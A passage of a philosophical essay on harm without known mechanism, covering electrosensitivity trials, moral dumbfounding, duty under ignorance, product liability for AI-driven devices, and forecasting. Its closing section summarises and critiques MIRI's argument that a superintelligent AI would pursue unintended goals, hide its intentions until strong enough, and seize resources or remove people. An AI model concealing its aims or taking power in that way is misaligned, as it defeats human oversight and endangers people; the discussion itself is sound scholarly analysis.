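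One of the larger trials, *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, tested 44 sensitive people and 115 others with signals like those from a phone mast. The researchers found that the sensitive group couldn't detect the signals and that one type had no effect on anyone's well-being. They found a reaction to a newer type, but dismissed it as an artefact of the experiment. Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, argued that the data showed real reactions to both types. A single positive result that the researchers explain away is a fair reason to repeat the experiment, but the many similar experiments by other teams, taken together, don't support Cohen and colleagues.

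Critics have also raised more general objections. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* objects that the trials rely on patients' reports and that stray fields in the laboratory might have affected people even when the transmitter was off. Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, reviewed the experiments for such flaws, including ones that could produce a false positive, such as imperfect blinding, which would help participants guess correctly. Another objection is that short trials can't reveal slow effects. *Electrohypersensitivity* accepts this but argues that the trials test exactly what many patients say happens to them. Studies of long-term exposure to radio-frequency fields haven't found a link with such symptoms either, though that evidence is less certain.

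If the fields aren't responsible, one possible cause is the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* reanalyzed data from two earlier trials, one of which included 48 sensitive people and 132 others. Its results suggest that believing the transmitter was on made sensitive people feel worse, whether or not it was on.

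### Whether she is harmed and what harms her

None of these trials shows that the patients are well. Suppose that Petra has 6 units of distress whenever she thinks a transmitter is on and 2 when she thinks it is off. In blind sessions, her distress depends on what she thinks, not on whether the transmitter is on. On the counterfactual account, the field does not harm her, because she would have felt the same without it. Believing that it is on harms her by 4 units, and the other 2 have some cause that nobody has found. A doctor who tells Petra that nothing is wrong with her has misread the trial, because it tested what harms her, not whether she is harmed.

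Petra's word is excellent evidence that she is suffering. It is much weaker evidence of the cause, because she can't feel what causes her headaches. She may have noticed that they come on near phone masts, but if she dreads the masts, we would expect her to notice this pattern whether or not the signals do anything.

In Vienna everyone could see that women were dying, and the dispute was over the cause. When newborns had surgery without anaesthesia, doctors doubted the harm itself. Evidence can therefore be strong on whether there is harm and almost useless on what causes it, or the reverse. Even when it is strong on both, it may not reveal the mechanism, as with thalidomide after 1961.

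### Condemning without a reason

When someone claims to know that an outcome is bad but can't say what is bad about it, there is no death rate to check the claim against. Psychologists have studied a related case, in which people say an act is wrong but can't say why. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard three stories, including one about cannibalism, and the experimenters asked them to do two unpleasant but harmless things, such as drinking juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach.

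The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The share of students who thought the act was all right rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end, so about two-thirds still condemned it. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding", meaning that someone is puzzled to find no reasons for a judgment but stubbornly keeps it.

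If most people readily condemn things for no reason, "I can't say why, but it's bad" is poor evidence that something is bad. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons. They asked 24 students to rate how believable claims in the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it for anyone.

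In a second study, Royzman and colleagues imitated the original interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. Nobody changed their mind when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. But the students went from endorsing about two of the listed reasons each to almost none, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when asked, all 21 still thought the act would have bad consequences. Most of those asked to explain this inconsistency said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

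A third study looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Out of 53 students, 14 both believed that the siblings would come to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still answered that the act was not all right. One of them explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, and two changed their views when they noticed the conflict. The fourth kept his judgment without finding a reason for it. Royzman and colleagues conclude that true dumbfounding is extremely rare, at 1 in 53. Counting all 53 students favors their conclusion, because 39 of them could not have qualified. One in 14 would be a fairer rate, though 14 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

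Later studies found more dumbfounding than Royzman's but much less than the original interviews suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), 17% of responses in interviews were admissions of having no reason, and 16% to 20% of people admitted this in two computer tasks. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues also found dumbfounding in samples of 165 people in China, 181 in India, and 264 mostly from North Africa and the Middle East. They counted people as dumbfounded if they said "It's just wrong" or admitted to having no reason. Royzman's team would object that such remarks can be shorthand for a rule. Six of their students first said something like "It's immoral", and all six appealed to moral norms when the interviewer asked them to say more.

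These studies are about wrongness, and the story was supposed to contain no harm. But they are relevant to unexplained judgments of harm, because the students who seemed to have no reason were mostly worried about a harm they had stopped mentioning. The official who turned down Carmita Wood's claim might likewise have concluded that she had no complaint worth mentioning.

### Taking someone's word for it

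In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding, which a person lacks when they know that something is wrong but can't explain why. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. If he knows that it is wrong, Eleanor may now know it too, but she doesn't understand why.

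Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the conclusion from the reasons, and she can do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can't, so if someone offers her an egg or an oyster, she has to ring her friend again. Semmelweis had a similar problem with causes in 1847. He knew that matter from corpses was deadly, but not what made it so, and he didn't see in time that a living patient could be just as dangerous.

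Hills accepts that testimony can pass on moral knowledge, but thinks we usually have reason not to rely on it. She thinks we should try to understand why an action is right or wrong, because a good person acts for the reasons that make her action right and can justify herself to others. If Eleanor gives up meat only because a friend told her that eating it is wrong, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

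This is a more convincing worry about how to live than about what to believe. Suppose Tom has a nickname for a colleague, and his wife tells him that the colleague hates it. Tom can't see what is wrong with it. He would be a better friend if he could, but his wife has noticed something he missed, and it would be silly of him to go on believing that the nickname is harmless until he understands why it isn't.

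However, the subject of the testimony matters. Tom learns how his colleague feels, and he already knows that being humiliated is bad. We accept this sort of testimony all the time, for instance when someone describes a pain we have never had. By contrast, the farmer who disagrees with a philosopher about the lamb's painless death already has the facts. If he changes his mind simply because the philosopher tells him to, he is trusting her value judgment, which seems much odder.

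This may seem odd partly because the farmer has so little reason to think the philosopher is reliable. A patient can find out how often a surgeon's patients survive, but the farmer can't look up how often the philosopher has been right about badness, and other philosophers disagree with her. If so, he can in principle learn from testimony that an outcome is bad, but he will rarely be in a position to do so when the facts are already settled. He could if he had often disagreed with her before and had nearly always come to see, after thinking for himself, that she was right.

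### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

When someone says that a thing is harmful but can't say why, how far to trust her depends first on whether she can detect what she claims. Petra is the best judge of whether her head hurts, but testing her claim about the transmitter requires a comparison that could go against her, and the comparison did go against her. The comparison between the Vienna clinics could also have gone against Semmelweis. If the death rate among the doctors' patients had stayed at 10% in 1848, he would have had to give up his theory, as he had given up the one about the priest.

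We can test value judgments similarly, by changing the facts and seeing whether the judgments change with them. Of the 14 students in Royzman's third study who had no reason to disapprove, 10 said the act was all right. The other students' disapproval seems to have been largely a response to harm they expected, even if they explained it badly. Students who felt more disgust were also more likely to disapprove, but disgust no longer significantly predicted disapproval once the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive. If disgust had been the better predictor, we would have less reason to trust the judgment, because people feel disgust at many harmless things.

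Agreement is better evidence when people reached it independently. The women who met at Cornell had each gone through something similar before they heard one another's stories, so their agreement was good evidence of a real problem. People who blame their headaches on phone masts may agree because they have read the same warnings. In the village where everybody thinks girls have no use for reading, people learned this from their parents, so the agreement of a hundred neighbours is hardly better evidence than one neighbour's opinion.

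It also helps to know why the explanation is missing. A newborn can't talk, Wood had no word for what had happened to her, and nobody in 1847 knew what bacteria could do. In each case, we would expect no explanation even if the harm was real. The man who thinks being left-handed is bad for people has no such excuse. He can talk, he has all the concepts he needs, and left-handed people can tell him how their lives are going.

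Nagel's contented man with the mind of an infant is a harder case. Most people feel sure that his condition is bad for him, but to judge whether it is bad in itself, we have to set aside everything he has lost. We may not be able to do that, just as Royzman's students couldn't believe that Julie and Mark would be fine, even when the interviewer insisted. If we can't, our certainty that something terrible has happened to him may still be right, but it is weak evidence that his condition is bad in itself.

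## What ignorance of a harm changes about duty, blame and liability

Before 1847, a doctor in Vienna's First Clinic could give a woman fatal childbed fever without suspecting it. If someone had later accused him of killing her, he could have truthfully said that he had no way of knowing, which is a good defence. That defence can make her death seem less bad than one that somebody should have prevented, but she lost as much as she would have if he had infected her on purpose. His ignorance bears on what he ought to have done and whether he deserves blame. Much of the appeal of the idea that badness depends on understanding comes from confusing duty and blame with how bad the death was for her.

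### Jackson's drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case, retold by Feldman and others, that separates the questions. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will certainly give him partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and nobody can tell which is which. If we give the outcomes made-up values, we can calculate each drug's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

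| Drug | What it may do | Value for John | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Partial relief | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| B | Cure or death | 100 or −900 | 0.5 each | −400 |
| C | Cure or death | 100 or −900 | 0.5 each | −400 |

Jill's evidence strongly favours A. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, the expected value of B is 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*), or 1000*p* − 900. This is more than A's value of 60 only if she is more than 96% sure that B is the cure.

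But Jill also knows that A is not the best drug for John, since one of the other two, B or C, would give him 100 units instead of 60. Ignorance harms him here in a familiar way, by depriving him of the better treatment he would have received if somebody had been able to tell B and C apart.

Suppose that Jill gives John drug B anyway and it kills him. His death is equally bad for him whether a pathologist later finds out how the drug stopped his heart or nobody ever does. Jill should also have counted his death as −900 in her calculation beforehand. Her evidence determined how likely his death was, but not how bad it would be. Calculating an expected value requires a value for each possible outcome, so even a theory on which duty depends entirely on evidence needs outcomes whose badness does not depend on that evidence.

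The same is true if we are unsure whether an outcome is bad. A farmer might think it equally likely that a painless death does a lamb no harm and that it does the lamb 20 units of harm. He could reasonably plan as if the harm were 10 units, but he doesn't think it is 10, since he is sure it is either 0 or 20. This shows only that the amount of harm doesn't change with the farmer's confidence, not that the true amount could be impossible for anyone to recognize.

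### What Jill ought to do

Philosophers disagree about whether duty, like badness, can depend on facts no one knows. A fact-relative duty is what a person ought to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know. An evidence-relative duty is what she ought to do given the evidence available to her. If B is in fact the cure, Jill has a fact-relative duty to give B and an evidence-relative duty to give A. Philosophers disagree about which of these is her real moral duty.

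Spelman, in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, calls the fact-relative view "objectivism" and notes that philosophers have traditionally formulated consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics as versions of it. The drug case is awkward for objectivists. Jill knows that A isn't the best drug, so if her duty is to do what is actually best, she knows that giving A would be wrong. To have any chance of doing her duty, she would have to risk John's life. Objectivists usually reply that giving A is wrong but blameless, while giving B would be reckless even if it turned out to be right. This reply is consistent, but it means a conscientious doctor would deliberately do what she knew was wrong.

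However, the evidence-relative view has trouble with advice. Suppose Jill asks a pharmacist what she ought to do, and he knows that B is the cure. "Give the patient B" seems to be the correct answer, even though Jill's evidence still favoured A when she asked. A defender of the view can say that the pharmacist's answer gives her new evidence and so becomes true once she has heard it. But Jill's question seemed to already have an answer, which the pharmacist knew and she didn't.

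Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has both senses. Jill needs the evidence-relative sense when she has to choose a drug, because she can't act on facts she doesn't have. The fact-relative sense explains why it was worth asking the pharmacist.

Objectivists who judge acts by their consequences face a larger problem. We have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be, a predicament Hajek calls "cluelessness" in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. John's recovery might lead to a marriage, and in three generations to a tyrant or a great doctor. If Jill's duty depends on all this, she can never know what it is. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, answers that this should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one. Whether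 or not he is right about duty, cluelessness gives us no reason to doubt that the tyranny would be bad for the people who lived under it.

Hajek thinks objective consequentialism has a worse problem, because it relies on a startling assumption about what would have happened if we had acted differently. If he is right, the counterfactual account of harm may have the same problem.

The evidence-relative view can also be hard to apply. Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility for help. The calculation looks simple in Jackson's case because there are only three drugs, a handful of outcomes and convenient probabilities. A real doctor would have to think of every treatment and all its possible outcomes, then find a probability and a value for each outcome.

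Evidence can also give people different duties towards victims who are equally badly off. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) uses this to answer the complaint that consequentialists can't explain why we should look after our friends and family first. A woman can usually predict what will help her own son much better than what will help a child she has never met. If both children have equally bad toothaches, for example, she knows which dentist her son trusts. Acting on what is likely to do good will therefore often mean concentrating on her son.

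### Duties nobody could know about

Jill has a safe option, but in *Unknowable Obligations* (1995) the philosopher Roy Sorensen imagines a case without one. You face two buttons, one of which will destroy the city of Greensboro while the other will save it. Doing nothing also destroys the city, and you have no way of knowing which button is which. Sorensen thinks you ought to push the button that saves Greensboro, even though you can only guess which one it is. He argues that people can have obligations they could not possibly know about.

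He is arguing against a principle called Access, which holds that a person is obliged to do something only if she can know that she is obliged to do it. Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends the principle from Sorensen's objections, though he stays agnostic about whether it is true. He thinks it has a good deal of intuitive support:

1. If I destroy Greensboro by pushing the wrong button, I have a good excuse, because I had no way of knowing that this would be wrong.
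2. If I have a good excuse, pushing the button wasn't wrong.
3. If it wasn't wrong, I had no obligation to refrain from it.

The second step is doubtful, because an excuse might show only that I don't deserve blame. Sider himself is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy.

One of Sorensen's objections is that Access makes too many other facts knowable. He argues that if I can know my obligations, I must also be able to know the background facts they depend on, which might include the distant consequences of an act or whether God exists. Sider replies that God's existence is a background fact only if God's commands create our obligations or God plays some similar role. People who find Access attractive will in any case prefer a moral theory that makes duty depend on things such as the person's own motives and beliefs.

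Sider adds in a footnote, crediting Feldman, that we can sometimes know of an obligation without knowing what grounds it. A reliable moral authority might tell us about it, as Eleanor's friend told her that eating meat was wrong. So even if every duty must be knowable, it doesn't follow that anyone must be able to understand why it is a duty.

Sorensen also argues that Access would rule out vague duties. Suppose I have made a promise so vague that it is indeterminate whether I am obliged to vote. Then I can't know that I am obliged to vote, so according to Access I am not, and the matter was never indeterminate. Sider finds the mistake in the first step, from indeterminacy to my being unable to know. If it is indeterminate whether I am obliged, it is also indeterminate whether it is true that I am. It may follow that I can't definitely know that I am obliged, but it doesn't follow that I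 definitely can't know it.

### Burning the will

Sorensen objects that Access "dumbs down ethics" (quoted in Bondar 2022, *Access and Unknowable Obligations*), because people could get rid of their duties by making themselves more ignorant. For example, an heir might suspect that his parents' will requires him to give part of his inheritance to charity, and burn the only copy without reading it. If the will was the only possible source of the duty and the only way to learn of it, he can no longer know that he has it, so Access implies that he may keep all the money.

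Sider accepts this, but thinks it sounds worse than it is. Once the will is gone, the heir cannot know what was in it, and keeping the money no longer seems wrong. It would be objectionable to say that he had no duty to donate before he burned the will, or that burning it was all right. Access implies neither, because while the will existed, he could have read it and could have known that he shouldn't destroy it.

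Sorensen replies that the heir could also keep himself ignorant of his duty not to burn the will, then of his duty not to keep himself ignorant of that, and so on. Sider points out that each step describes a new case, and that he can answer each one by saying that the heir did wrong when he made himself ignorant. He also doubts that the series gets very far, because it is hard to imagine what a person would have to do to evade the tenth duty. Bondar is less satisfied, and argues that the duty not to make one's duties unknowable is itself, from a certain perspective, unknowable.

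A defender of Access might avoid the dispute by requiring only that the heir could have known of his duty at some time. Sider advises against this. If an heir reasonably puts off reading the will until the next day, and an accident destroys it overnight, the weaker principle would allow that he still has to give away the money, even though he never had a chance to find out.

No defence like this would work for badness. Suppose the charity would have spent the money on a well, and without it villagers keep drinking dirty water and falling ill. By burning the will, the heir may have ended his duty to donate, but he hasn't made anyone's illness less bad. If an outcome were bad only when somebody could know that it was bad, a mayor could stop the illness from being bad by making sure that no evidence of it could ever be found. That is absurd in a way that Sider's conclusion about the heir is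 not. Wright's view avoids this absurdity because it covers only moral truths.

### Blame and foreseeability

Sider is more confident about a principle concerning blame, which is roughly that an act is blameworthy only if the person could have known that it would be blameworthy. Philosophers who reject Access need such a principle to explain why "I couldn't have known" seems to excuse the person who pushed the wrong button. They can say that she did the wrong thing but that nobody should blame her.

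Sider leaves the exact condition for blame open. Perhaps it is enough that the person could have found good reason to believe the act would be blameworthy, or perhaps she escapes blame as long as her ignorance isn't her own fault. For harms, the condition is usually foreseeability, which means that a person is to blame for a harm only if she could reasonably have foreseen that her act might cause it.

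A person can foresee a harm without understanding its mechanism. Imagine three doctors who each infect a woman with childbed fever. The first works in Vienna in 1846 and has no reason to suspect his hands. The second works in the same clinic in late 1848, has seen death rates fall with chlorine handwashing, and skips it because he is in a hurry. He can't excuse himself by saying that nobody knows what the chlorine removes. The third works in Copenhagen and has read only the early, unconvincing results. How much he is to blame depends on how seriously he should have taken them.

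People can also be responsible for what they fail to foresee. The heir who burns the will is to blame for burning it, even if Sider is right that he does nothing wrong by keeping the money afterwards. Similarly, a company that avoids testing a drug for fear of the results can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know the drug was harmful.

It is less clear whether not knowing that an outcome is bad excuses a person. The professor who kissed Carmita Wood in a lift lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but he didn't need it to notice that she hadn't invited the kiss. The neighbours of the girl who never learned to read have a better excuse, since everyone they have ever met shares their view that this isn't bad for her. Some philosophers would excuse them completely, while others would say they should have listened when she asked for stories.

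Blame doesn't require a bad outcome either. If Jill gambles on drug B and it cures John, he gets 100 units, the best possible result, but she still deserves blame for taking an even chance of killing him.

### Who pays for an unexplained injury

Courts regularly have to decide who should bear the cost of an injury that nobody fully understands. Their rules for this differ in how they treat ignorance.

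| Rule | What the injured person has to prove, besides the injury | What ignorance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The claim normally fails if nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind |
| Inference of fault from the accident | Accidents like this rarely happen unless someone in the defendant's position has been careless | The injured person needn't know what the defendant did wrong |
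| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The maker is liable even if it was as careful as possible |
| Strict liability with a state-of-science defence | The same as under strict liability | The maker escapes if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant under strict liability doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. English law combines strict liability with negligence. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 adds "no fault" liability for defective products to the ordinary common law of physical harm.

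Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer fault from the accident itself. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a building onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but the court allowed him to rely on the accident as evidence of carelessness, because barrels don't normally fall out of buildings unless someone has been careless.

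Arithmetic shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose that 1 warehouse in 20 is careless, that a careless one drops a barrel on 1 day in 1,000, and that a careful one does so on 1 day in 100,000. Before the accident, the odds that this warehouse is careless are 1 to 19. The accident is 100 times more likely if it is careless, so the odds rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. We can reach this figure without knowing how the barrel fell, but only if we know roughly how often such accidents happen to careful people. A single malformed baby in 1959 would not have justified inferring that a drug company was careless, because babies are sometimes born with malformations when nobody has been careless.

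### When a court must presume a defect

Strict liability helps a claimant who can't prove fault, but she may still be unable to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused her injury. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) addresses this problem. It counts software as a product and covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

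Suppose Omar has an insulin pump whose software adjusts the dose by learning from his blood sugar readings. One night it gives him far too much insulin and he suffers brain damage. Nobody can explain why the software chose that dose. His claim might go like this:

1. Omar proves that he has suffered the injury. No presumption can do this for him.
2. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
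3. The court also presumes a defect if Omar shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury. The directive's preamble, in the text of the Council of the European Union, gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
4. If the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence but the case is so complex that Omar would still find it excessively difficult to prove, he has to show only that the pump was *likely* to be defective, or that a defect was a likely cause of his injury. The court must then presume whichever he couldn't prove, or both.
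5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that Omar had also injected himself that evening.

Under the preamble's passage on artificial intelligence, Omar can show that he faces excessive difficulties without explaining the system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove.

He can show that a defect is likely without knowing what happened inside the pump. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so he needn't point to a faulty line of code. He could show that pumps of this model give dangerous overdoses far more often than others do, much as Semmelweis compared the two clinics. A court can also find his pump defective without examining it if another from the same production series has proved defective. The manufacturer can't avoid liability simply because the software's behaviour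 was unexpected. The preamble states that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

These rules only take effect through national law, and many governments are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and that 13 of the 27 member states had reported no significant progress. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to obtain. The Irish government expected to meet the 9 December deadline, but according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it had published no draft law by 4 December.

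Some countries are going further or considering it. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a centre-right member argued that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

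### Defects that science could not have found

Omar could prove all this and still lose, because Article 11 of the directive exempts a manufacturer that proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer can't use the defence just because it hadn't read the relevant research. The relevant time can extend beyond the sale to the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which can include the time during which the company is still able to update the product's software.

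As the directive is worded, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have explained it. Semmelweis discovered a danger that he couldn't explain. Likewise, if ordinary testing would have shown that Omar's pump sometimes gave dangerous doses, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to use the defence merely because no engineer can say why.

The defence is controversial because it leaves the victim to bear the cost of a defect that neither side could have found. Its supporters think that companies would otherwise be reluctant to develop new products. Critics answer that the company profits from the product and can insure itself more easily than Omar can. The directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They may also exclude it for particular kinds of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest.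 Hungary has limited its use for medicines. A patient injured by an undiscoverable defect in a medicine could therefore receive compensation in one country but not in another.

Time limits also make compensation depend on what people know. Omar must start a claim within three years of when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. His right normally expires ten years after the pump came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Under such rules, the families of the thalidomide children could have sued once doctors identified the drug as the cause in 1961, four years after it went on sale. If they had needed to wait until someone discovered how it deformed limbs, in 2018, every claim would have expired decades earlier.

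## Whether a forecast of harm needs a mechanism

The families of the thalidomide children could show a court their children's injuries long before anyone knew how the drug had caused them, but someone who predicts a harm has no injury to show. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse next winter but can't say why. If she is right, the collapse will be as bad for the people on the bridge as one she could have explained. But people deciding whether to use the bridge also need to know how likely it is to fall, and it isn't obvious that an unexplained prediction should change their minds.

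Past cases can support a forecast of harm even when no one knows the mechanism. Semmelweis didn't know about bacteria, but he could predict that more women would die if doctors stopped washing their hands, because he had seen deaths fall when they started. Nobody has figures like his for a disaster that has never happened, so anyone who forecasts one needs some other reason to expect it.

### Prediction and prophecy

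The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a prediction deserves attention only if a good explanation supports it, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he agrees that such an explanation separates legitimate prediction from prophecy.

Deutsch gives an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole or only frozen sea. As Deutsch retells the argument, icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North Pole, so there must be a southern continent. Inferring a southern continent because explorers had found continents everywhere else would have been a much worse argument.

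Deutsch also argues that much of the future is unpredictable in principle:

1. What happens to a civilisation depends partly on what people will discover.
2. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery, because anyone who did would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict what happens to a civilisation, as far as that depends on future discoveries.

In 1900, scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could supply energy, so a forecast of energy production would have left out nuclear power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew nuclear power was coming might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and prevent global warming, because he couldn't have foreseen the movement that turned people against it.

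Deutsch accepts some forecasts of disaster. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the earth in the next thousand years, because they have good explanations of how such objects move. He thinks they can't do the same for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. He also doesn't accept the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, although Ord claims only that this is the right order of magnitude.

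### Lack of knowledge as the source of evils

In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, by the journalist John Horgan, Deutsch says that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply the knowledge. He is talking about what causes evils and what would cure them, not what makes them bad. A village may lose its children to cholera because nobody there knows that the well is dirty. But the deaths would have been just as bad if the villagers had known everything about cholera and still had no way to stop it.

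Deutsch also told Horgan that nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery. If that is true, and if it is worth understanding why pain is bad, then McGinn is wrong to think that we can never understand it.

### Losing to Kasparov

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, that we can sometimes predict how a process will end without being able to predict any of its steps. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell how their moves would differ, so in any position he would guess the same next move for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes Kasparov is good enough to achieve it.

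A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through a strange city can confidently predict that they will reach it, even though he can't predict a single turn. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they are starting from.

Kasparov may win a chess game with an idea that nobody has had before, and we can predict that he will win without having the idea ourselves. So an outcome can depend on a discovery and still be predictable, which is a problem for the last step of Deutsch's argument. But the example doesn't refute Deutsch's claim that predictions need good explanations. Yudkowsky doesn't know the mechanism, the particular moves by which Kasparov will win, but he has a good explanation for why Kasparov will probably find some winning series of moves.

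Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend a much larger forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that both men reviewed, uses the chess program Stockfish to explain it. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

1. If companies continue as they are, they will probably build superintelligent AI, which would be much better than people at everything from science to military strategy.
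2. A superintelligent AI would pursue its goals persistently, because a system can't complete long and difficult tasks without doing so.
3. Its goals would not be the ones its developers intended, because present methods of training shape how a system behaves without reliably giving it particular goals.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, so the system would try to take what people need to live, and might remove people as a threat.
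5. It would succeed, for the same reason that Stockfish beats us at chess.

MIRI accepts that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", but denies that this is a reason for optimism. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't know which numbers will come up, but she would be wrong to conclude that she is as likely to win as to lose. MIRI thinks most of the goals a superintelligence might have would be fatal for us, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments act.

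### How much of the chess forecast carries over

The forecast that Stockfish will beat an amateur rests on a long track record. Chess ratings turn such records into probabilities. If your opponent's rating is *d* points higher than yours, your expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The 2,400-point gap between a chess amateur rated 1100 and an engine rated 3500 gives the amateur an expected score of about one in a million. No such rating exists for a superintelligent AI, since nobody has built one, so MIRI relies on records from narrower fields. In the board game Go, for example, AI went in a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best ones. This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people at many other tasks, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI could defeat all of humanity, which no one has attempted.

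Chess also has fixed rules, and both players normally start with the same pieces. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games that a blogger called titotal, rated about 1100, played against the engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He won about 2% of games when it played without a rook, half when it played without its two bishops, and about 90% when it played without its queen. He lost all of the few games he tried in which it was missing only a knight, although he found that a grandmaster had won 80% of such games against another engine. So a big enough starting advantage can make up for an enormous difference in skill, and how big it has to be depends on how good the weaker player is.

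People would start with an advantage over a new AI, because they would own the factories, power stations and weapons. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would hide its intentions or make itself indispensable until it was strong enough to win. It might also be like a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, and so get through nearly two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that the need to run experiments would keep its research from speeding up as much as its thinking. These points are reasonable, but they are about how the AI would get from a weak position to a strong one, and the chess forecast didn't require us to know anything like that.

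Finally, chess has a defined goal, and one player can win only if the other doesn't. In the airport example too, Yudkowsky knows where his friend is trying to go. If he got into a stranger's car, he couldn't predict the destination, though he might predict that the stranger would stop for petrol, since most long journeys require it. MIRI's fourth step is like the prediction about petrol. It depends on the AI wanting something that leaves too little for us, but we don't need to know what that is.

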